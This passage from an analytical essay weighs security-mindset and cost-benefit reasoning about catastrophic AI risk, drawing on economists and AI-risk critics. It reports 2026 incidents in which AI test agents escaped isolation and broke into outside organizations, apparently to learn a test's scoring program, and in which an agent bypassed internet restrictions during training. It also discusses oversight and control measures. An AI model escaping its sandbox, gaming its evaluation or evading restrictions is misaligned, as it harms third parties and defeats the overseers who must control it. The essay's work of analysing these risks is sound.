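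Pope also says that nobody would recommend the security mindset for raising children. Parents don't try to prove that a child will have exactly the goals they intend, yet most children turn out well enough. This is good evidence that a mind can develop acceptable values without a guarantee. It is weaker evidence about what standard a developer should meet, because one child's faults affect relatively few people, while a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same faults.

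### Waiting for a demonstration

The fourth step depends on the third premise, that some failures leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky doesn't think every app needs the rigor of a space probe. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), his character Coral says that if software can't destroy anything important, its makers should probably fix bugs as they appear. Arbital makes a similar point about word processors, but recommends a stricter method for nuclear control rods and, above all, for advanced AI.

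*Security Mindset* explains how developers benefit from repeated tries. Its author tested one organization's website every year and kept finding the same flaw, which let an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. Each year the organization blocked the latest attack without fixing the cause. Software makers needed many such failures to understand the right fix. Alignment researchers may not get many real examples of the failures they most want to prevent, so the author wants them to keep listing hypothetical ones, even after that seems pointless.

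Pope thinks Yudkowsky overestimates how often new methods in machine learning fail. Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a way of training image generators, were too finicky to have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked in less than 24 hours. But if the first attempt had failed, Goodfellow could have tried again the next day. His success is some evidence that new methods can work quickly, but not that a failure would be survivable.

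Another complaint is that people in security remember only the field's failures. One participant in these debates mentions Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips that sounded alarming but proved so hard to exploit reliably and secretly that few people worried about it. Someone who remembers only the attacks that succeeded will overestimate how dangerous the next strange flaw is. Some critics therefore want people who raise alarms about AI to follow a hackers' slogan, "POC || GTFO", which roughly means "show a proof of concept or go away".

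Following the slogan would limit the untestable claims that Herley complains about. It is a good rule for deciding whom to believe about a flaw in a web browser, where a harmless demonstration can settle the matter. Researchers can't safely give a full demonstration that an AI can cause an irreversible catastrophe, so they have to use smaller demonstrations and argue about what those imply.

Alignment researchers often disagree about proposed problems. Some worried that training could create self-reinforcing patterns that steer it away from its intended goal. One person built an example with 16 parameters, though the setup was very unlike normal training. About two and a half years later, someone else tried a more realistic version with 1,000 parameters and got very different results, which weakly suggested that larger systems have less of the problem. Real models have billions of parameters,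 and the experiments changed few minds. By contrast, cryptographers could check the attack on HAWK within hours.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, then published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

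At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Anderson could treat Anthropic's case as more support for his findings on cash machines. The models escaped their tests partly because people had misconfigured the tests, and a routine check might have prevented the breaches. Developers who worry only about exotic failures may neglect such checks. Both companies were also able to investigate and change their procedures, so these failures did allow a second try.

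But a configuration error does harm only if something exploits it. Here, hundreds of agents kept looking for ways to learn more about their test, and continued the search in another company's systems. The attack on Hugging Face made no money, so the need to make a profit, which restrains most criminals, would not have prevented it. The agents' interest in the scoring program also fits the first premise well, since their task was to complete the test, and the scoring program only measured whether they had.

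These cases show that capable agents will sometimes search persistently and cross boundaries their developers meant to keep in place. They don't show that the agents wanted to harm people or escape human control. The agents had been instructed to hack, so their behavior is weaker evidence of how models behave on ordinary tasks. No one can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many similar tests ended without one.

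A later incident was different because it happened during a training run. On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. By then, the company had had two months to learn from the attack on Hugging Face. A second try gives developers a chance to fix a problem but doesn't guarantee that they will.

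### Theft, misuse and the model's own conduct

A developer has to prevent thieves from stealing the model, people from misusing it, and the model from doing harm on its own. People often discuss these problems together as "AI security", but the critics' arguments apply differently to each.

| | Theft of the model | Misuse by people | The model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the attacker | Money, staff and the risk of arrest | Little for each attempt, but much more for turning an answer into harm | The computing, tools and access that the developer provides |
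| Who bears the burden of defense | Mostly the developer's staff | Ordinary users, through refusals and higher prices | People who have to check or approve what the model does |
| Usable failure data | Fair for ordinary break-ins, poor for espionage | Plentiful for attempts, scarce for serious harm | Tests and a few incidents, but nothing on the worst case |

Theft is the problem most like ordinary computer security. The thieves are people with budgets, so a developer can match its defenses to those budgets, as RAND's levels do. Some thieves will probably have a lot to spend. *Part 1 direct help with AI info and computer security* cites an analysis by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, who think advanced attackers are very likely to target organizations that develop highly capable AI. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, expects models that find software flaws to make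 the near future more dangerous, but thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage because AI will also write more secure software.

Misuse involves adaptive opponents, as Pope acknowledges. They can retry easily and share whatever works, so one successful jailbreak can be used many times. The usability critique is also strongest here, because every extra filter affects millions of people who mean no harm. Developers can measure both refusals of harmless requests and attempted jailbreaks, then compare filters by their results. They can also learn from the website owner who blocked each year's attack but never fixed the cause. *Security Mindset* reports eventually finding ways to eliminate only about 80% of web flaws for good, usually by taking dangerous abilities away from programmers. Removing abilities is harder with a chatbot, because the chemistry knowledge that helps a student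 may also help a poisoner.

The economic critique applies least well to the model's own conduct. A model has no wages to earn, and Lampson's threat of jail does not deter it. However, its developer can limit its time and tools, run it thousands of times in simulation, and retrain it, which are advantages no bank has over a burglar. Schneier's prediction about defenders is less reassuring here because it assumes that their own AI is on their side.

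The compliance budget still applies to the people supervising the model. MIRI prefers a system that waits for an operator to approve a new capability over one that relies on the operator to stop it in time. If 1,200 agents each asked for approval 20 times a day, and each request took 30 seconds to check, checking them would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working full-time. Nearly all the requests would be harmless, so these people would soon learn to click OK without checking, like the office worker with her warning box. A rule that suspends a system only after it improves unusually fast interrupts people much less.

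Only Anderson's critique applies fully to all three dangers. *Security Mindset* reports that the best predictor of a company's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported and rewarded security work. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered, while customers and other victims bear much of the cost of such breaches. An AI company whose model caused a catastrophe would likewise bear only a small part of the loss. The post suggests paying bounties to people who report dangerous AI projects. It adds that an unclaimed billion-dollar bounty would be some evidence that no such project existed, but only if insiders trusted the offer and felt safe accepting it.

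### The price of strictness

Coral, a fictional character, estimates that building a novel system securely takes at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less, and calls this estimate very optimistic. A three-year project would take at least four and a half years, and a six-year project at least eight. Coral also warns that any tool that speeds up careful work can speed up careless work even more, so a cautious developer should expect careless rivals to finish first.

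An insecure project may not be worth improving. Coral puts the odds against a badly run drone company building a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1, and guesses that good advice might improve those odds fivefold. That would raise the company's chance of success from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise another project's chance from 15% to 47%. Partial improvements count here, unlike in the binary model. This is closer to Hausken's cases, where early spending achieves little.

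The same commenter on the Arbital page raised what may be the best objection to borrowing strict standards now. Some approaches to alignment had obvious practical defects, such as making AI a hundred times as expensive to run, while others had flaws that only the security mindset would reveal. A researcher who works on the second kind of flaw has less time for the first. The commenter wanted to find something workable first and become stricter later, and guessed that early cryptographers would have been right to do the same. This is sensible as long as there is time to become stricter before the systems are dangerous. The commenter thought there would be, because they found Yudkowsky's claims about very sudden progress implausible.

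Alignment also lacks an exact goal. The online *Resources for Chapter 10* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". Nobody can turn that into a formal game with exact rules for deciding whether an attacker has won, as cryptographers do with signatures. A hundredfold increase in running costs is also a far greater burden than adding two bytes to a key.

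Some parts of the problem come close to meeting the cryptographers' conditions. A developer can require that a hacking test have no route to real systems, and other engineers can check this. The check should cost little compared with training a model, though the attack on Hugging Face suggests that isolating capable agents is harder than it sounds. The developer can set a near-absolute standard for its test environments while accepting that it can't yet define one for a model's motives.

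Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticizes one of the book's central arguments and describes an approach that controls both an AI's motivations and its options. Controlling both could allow a weaker standard for each. If a model had a 1% chance of dangerous motives, and the limits on its options had an independent 1% chance of failing, the combined risk would be one in 10,000. But the limits are most likely to fail against a model that is trying to get past them. If they failed half the time against such a model, the risk would be one in 200, which is half the risk with no limits.

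## Does cost-benefit reasoning hold for catastrophic and irreversible AI failures?

A bank can use expected losses to decide how much to spend on preventing card fraud because it sees thousands of similar frauds a year, survives all of them, and can change its checks when losses rise. An AI failure that killed everyone would happen only once and leave nobody to make changes. Economists can still compare the cost of preventing such a failure with the benefit, but the benefit usually comes out so large that almost any precaution looks worthwhile, which makes the comparison less useful.

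### What ordinary security economics assumes

Courtney and Herley used averages, which suit frequent harms. When a loss is very rare, a firm can't tell from its own accounts whether it spent the right amount on protection.

Ordinary losses also have an upper limit. NotPetya's heavy-tailed losses strained insurers, but no company could lose more than it owned. If the possible losses have no limit, the expected loss may not be finite, and cost-benefit reasoning would then justify any amount of spending.

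Security economics relies on people and institutions surviving a failure. Insurers pay claims out of premiums from customers who had no losses, courts make careless firms compensate their victims, and banks learn from frauds against other banks. A developer can lose at most its whole company, whether its model kills 10,000 people or eight billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. A long record of survival is also weaker evidence about extinction than about fraud, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

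Herley had a measured rate for phishing, 0.37% of users a year, but nobody has such a rate for extinction by AI. If one expert puts the chance at 10% and another at 0.01%, their expected losses differ by a factor of 1,000, and there are no past cases to show who is closer.

### Eight billion lives at $10 million each

Economists often value a statistical life in the United States at about $10 million. This doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum. It means that people will pay about $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. By Herley's rule, a measure should cost less than the risk it removes times the harm. For a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by Δp, the limit is

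Δp × 8 billion × $10 million = Δp × $80 quadrillion.

Reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth $80 trillion, or $10,000 for every person alive. Removing one chance in a million of extinction is worth $80 billion, or $10 each.

Most people are much poorer than Americans and couldn't pay $10,000 for a small gain in safety. If the average value of a life were $1 million instead of $10 million, both sums would fall by a factor of ten. But both sums leave out future generations, and including them could make the totals many times larger.

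The same cost-benefit reasoning that justified users in not reading web addresses supports great caution when the possible loss is human extinction. But it then justifies nearly any precaution. A program that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 80 million. Nobody could detect so small an effect, so nobody could refute a claim that the program has it. Herley objected that claims about the benefits of password rules were also impossible to refute, though those rules cost much less.

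It may also be uncertain whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. Suppose an official thinks a licensing law is 51% likely to lower extinction risk by one in a million and 49% likely to raise it by the same amount, perhaps by driving research to less careful countries. The law's expected benefit is $1.6 billion. If she swaps the two percentages, the law has an expected harm of $1.6 billion. A two-point change in her probabilities, too small for anyone to justify, turns the expected benefit into an equally large expected harm.

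The same arithmetic is more useful for ranking measures than for approving them. If two programs each cost $1 billion and one seems ten times as likely to work, that one should get the money first, whatever the total risk is.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought that a cost-benefit calculation might have no finite answer for some catastrophes. His example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) is global warming, but he lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other disasters that might be comparable.

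His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people should give up today to make sure of one more unit of consumption in the future. Let c be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let η measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Apart from a discount for time, the answer is the average of

c^(−η)

over all possible futures. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value of η. In a future where people have half of today's consumption, an extra unit is then worth four times as much as it is now. At a quarter of today's consumption it is worth 16 times as much, and at an eighth 64 times. Each halving makes it four times as valuable.

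The average therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the disasters get worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of ending up with half of today's consumption. If each further halving is a fifth as likely as the one before, the disasters add 0.04, 0.032, 0.0256 and so on to the average, for a total of 0.2. If each is a third as likely, they add 0.04, 0.053, 0.071 and so on. Each term is larger than the last, so the total grows without limit. A distribution whose extremes become rare this slowly has a fat tail.

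Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have to learn the risks from limited data. Suppose that growth follows a bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes very rare, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. An analyst can estimate the width from data, but the data contain few or no extreme events, so the true curve might be wider. Once the analyst allows for this, extreme outcomes become much more likely than on the estimated curve. More data reduces the problem, but no finite amount removes it.

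He didn't think anyone should spend an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he assumed a level of consumption below which everyone dies. He set that level using λ, the value of avoiding the end of civilization, measured per person in years of consumption. With η = 2, people who face a probability q of that catastrophe should be willing to give up a fraction

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

of their consumption to prevent it. If q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, they should give up 83%. If λ is 100, roughly the usual value of one person's life, they should give up 33%. If it is 10,000, they should give up 98%. Weitzman admitted that he didn't know the right value of λ, and that it could decide the whole analysis.

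### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, answered that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines that people could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth. Under Weitzman's original assumption, they should spend it even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Nobody would do that, so Nordhaus concludes that extinction must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

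The tail must also be fat enough. Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the periods, usually because of war or a collapse in commodity prices. He then estimated how quickly larger falls became rarer. With an exponent of 3, which he used as a typical value, he calculated that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally observe. (By the usual definition of his exponent, 3 would be enough.)

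The 30 largest disasters in his data are less reassuring. Their exponent was 2.31, so each halving of consumption was about a fifth as likely as the one before. That is just enough for a finite answer when η is 2, and the margin of error includes values too low to give one. *Testing the dismal theorem* later applied a statistical test to three common models of the economics of climate change. Two gave no support to the theorem, but the third did with a low discount rate.

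Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the damage they would do shouldn't affect how much anyone spends on defense. Likewise, an AI safety measure deserves credit only for the disasters it would prevent, and a chatbot filter may do nothing about a model that hides its intentions.

He found "no loaded gun" for climate change, though he mentioned "robotic enslavement" as another possibility that deserves attention. His data provide little evidence about that possibility, because every country in them had survivors and most had neighbors who could trade or send aid.

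The objection to treating the harm as infinite seems right, since $80 quadrillion for eight billion lives is a finite sum. But Weitzman anticipated this objection. He wrote that anyone who removes the infinity by setting a limit gets an answer that depends on the limit, and a tenfold change in λ does change the answer.

### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a natural area, for instance by damming a canyon. People who decide not to build can change their minds later, but they can't restore the canyon once they dam it. If they expect to learn more about the canyon's value, building now takes away their chance to use what they learn. The expected benefits of such a project should therefore exceed its costs by a margin, which economists call option value, before anyone starts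 it.

Suppose a new AI model has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing $100 billion of benefits, and a 5% chance of being unsafe and doing $1 trillion of permanent damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $1 trillion, or $45 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefits by $10 billion but allow a test that shows for certain whether the model is safe. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.95 × $90 billion, or $85.5 billion.

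Waiting would still be worth $60.5 billion if the test caught only half of the unsafe models. But if it caught fewer than 19% of them, the developer would learn too little to justify the delay and would do better to release the model now.

Waiting can be irreversible too. Weitzman noted that greenhouse gases are very hard to remove from the atmosphere, but that a society also can't recover the money it spends on clean energy it turns out not to need. In AI, a developer who waits may permanently lose its lead over less careful rivals. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model within the year anyway, waiting costs the careful developer its $10 billion and leaves most of the danger in place. The option to wait, which is worth about $40 billion to everyone together, may therefore be worth nothing to one company acting alone.

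### A precautionary principle for catastrophes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the general precautionary principle because it can rule out every option, which is much the same reason Schneier rejects worst-case thinking. But in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defends narrower versions. When harm is serious and irreversible, he thinks governments should pay something to keep their options open, as Arrow and Fisher recommended. When the harm is catastrophic, they should take it seriously even if it is unlikely. And when they can't assign probabilities, it can be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case.

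He makes this last rule depend on the cost of prevention. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and nobody knows how likely it is. Preventing it for $10 billion makes sense if the chance is above 1%, and a government might well pay without knowing the exact probability. Preventing it for $900 billion makes sense only if the chance is above 90%. Someone who looked only at the worst case would pay in both situations.

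Comparing worst cases helps with AI decisions when one option is clearly more dangerous than the other. For example, leaving a hacking test connected to the internet is riskier than disconnecting it, which can't plausibly cause a catastrophe. But the comparison doesn't settle whether to halt all AI research for decades, because a halt could also lead to catastrophe if AI would have prevented a pandemic.

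### Trading growth against extinction

The $80 trillion figure leaves out what people would give up by being cautious. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, includes it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his first model, a society can use an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of use has a chance δ of killing everyone. The society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

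where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and gains 10%, so it is worth having. If δ is 2%, it costs 12%, and the society should stop immediately.

This formula does not depend on the size of the population, because eight billion people would share the growth as well as the danger. A huge number of lives at stake therefore does not by itself show that the AI is a bad bet.

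As people get richer, v rises, since they have more to live for and less use for another dollar. With δ at 1%, they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk. Jones describes his values for δ as "completely made up" and says the point is to see which factors affect the answer.

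His second model asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in order to have AI at all. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy. These are the highest acceptable risks:

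| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate directly offsets the added risk of death. When Jones gave the future more weight, the acceptable risk at η = 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brought infinite consumption but no medical progress. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because the model includes the longer lives of all future generations.

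That last result depends on adding up well-being across everyone who will ever live, and some people will take it as a reason to distrust that method. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and those people would accept less risk.

The model allows only a choice between using AI and not using it, and Jones says that it leaves out safety research and delay. His assumptions still allow a rough estimate of when delay is worthwhile. If AI would immediately cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, postponing it for a year would raise the average person's chance of dying that year by half a percentage point. Counting only deaths among people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that. If the medical benefits took decades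 to arrive, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. In August 2025, Tom Houlden reported an error in his code, which had found only local optima. The corrected version recommends a pause in some cases, which shows that the answer was easy to get wrong even with every assumption written down.

### Should such probabilities guide policy?

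Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't do cost-benefit calculations for AI catastrophes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they say a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. An AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They had made this case at length in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They concede there that concrete evidence may come too late, but reply that governments have to set priorities and already give little attention to some possible threats, such as alien invasion.

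Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system that takes its orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

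The incidents of 2026 only partly fit that expectation. The failures appeared in tests and training, before anyone had given the agents important work, but the agents still broke into other organizations' systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions about AI are wrong, rather than policies chosen by cost-benefit calculation. They favor resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage from shocks, whatever causes them. Examples are better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, bug bounties for hospitals and power grids, and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it would be hard to enforce when the techniques are widely known, and because one flaw could affect everyone if they all relied on a few models.

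They accept that this involves a real conflict, because spreading powerful AI widely would help many people defend themselves against criminals but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also object to restrictions that rest on beliefs many reasonable people reject, because they think a government owes its citizens a better justification.

The journalist Derek Thompson replied that AI's risks are unusual enough to justify unusual government action, since even developers don't know what abilities will emerge. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions can delay the spread of new abilities only by months. They also note that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the foundation of online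 banking. They admit that the transition to AI won't be smooth and that governments have so far done little to build resilience.

Even a delay of a few months may be worthwhile, though. Organizations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fix a known flaw everywhere, so delaying the release of a model that finds flaws by three months could give many of them time to fix what it finds. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that testing before release could help in this way, but they object to much stricter controls, such as a ban on freely available models.

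Resilience is a weaker answer to extinction than to crime, because there is no recovering from extinction the way a hospital restores its files from a backup. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that their defenses also make a catastrophe less likely, for example by keeping dangerous materials away from any person or AI system that tries to get them. That is plausible for an engineered disease, but less so for an AI system that finds a way to cause harm that nobody thought to defend against. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about jobs, but thinks the more important question is whether AI will change human life more than any earlier technology.

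Hubbard and Seiersen's defense of rough estimates also applies here. If a life is valued at $10 million, a government that rejects a $10 billion program as too expensive is implicitly estimating that the program would lower extinction risk by less than one in eight million. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an implicit estimate when they say that nonproliferation would increase the risks in the long run. If nobody can estimate the danger from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident in that claim.

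Their doubts matter more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. It passes a cost-benefit test if the total risk is above one in 80,000, so people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% should both support it. But "a tenth" is also a guess, and the measure might do nothing or make things worse. For expensive measures like this one, researching whether they work is often more useful than researching the exact size of the risk.

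### Risk thresholds in practice

Some industries set numerical limits on catastrophic risk. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours, and they can test parts thousands of times to estimate how often each will fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considered whether AI companies could do the same. It found that companies didn't seem to use risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Companies instead used capability thresholds, which require action once a model can do something dangerous.

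A capability threshold is easier to test than a risk threshold but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions about particular models.

Suppose a company will accept a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that its model helps someone carry out a deadly biological attack. It thinks ten people a year would try, and that a model at a certain capability level would give each of them a one-in-10,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is then about one in 1,000, so the model needs safeguards that stop at least nine attempts in ten. The company can test the model's knowledge and its safeguards. The number of people who would try is a guess, but others can challenge it once it is written down.

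### What the companies did in 2026

With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that pausing does little good if a rival will release a dangerous model anyway. That holds only if the rival really won't wait, and a developer that promises not to pause alone makes it less likely that anyone will pause first.

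Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28.

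Twenty-three days after that run began, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused more of its work. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI hasn't said what these delays cost. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) implies about $1.5 billion of revenue every two weeks. The August pause must have cost much less than that in immediate sales, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models. Its revenue may even have grown quickly during this period. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reported the nearly $70 billion figure at the end of September, though from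 unnamed sources. The larger loss was probably time against competitors, and customers also had to wait for any benefits from the new model.

Even at $1.5 billion, the August pause would pass the extinction test if it lowered the risk by about one in 50 million. Almost any pause would pass, so we learn little from the result. The companies seem to have paused because of particular failures they had seen, without relying on an estimate of extinction risk. This is closer to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, in which a developer waits because it expects to learn or fix something.

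By that standard, a pause should end when the developer has learned what it paused to find out. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), OpenAI will resume once it is confident that additional safeguards are in place. A specific condition, such as no escapes in a set number of attempts by outside testers, would be better because a company under pressure from competitors can decide that it is confident enough.

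In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of development and seek cooperation between countries. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators could make waiting more valuable by catching more unsafe models. In the invented example, each extra percentage point of unsafe models the test catches is worth $500 million. But evaluators don't solve the problem of a rival who won't wait. That would take coordination, which neither company can achieve alone.
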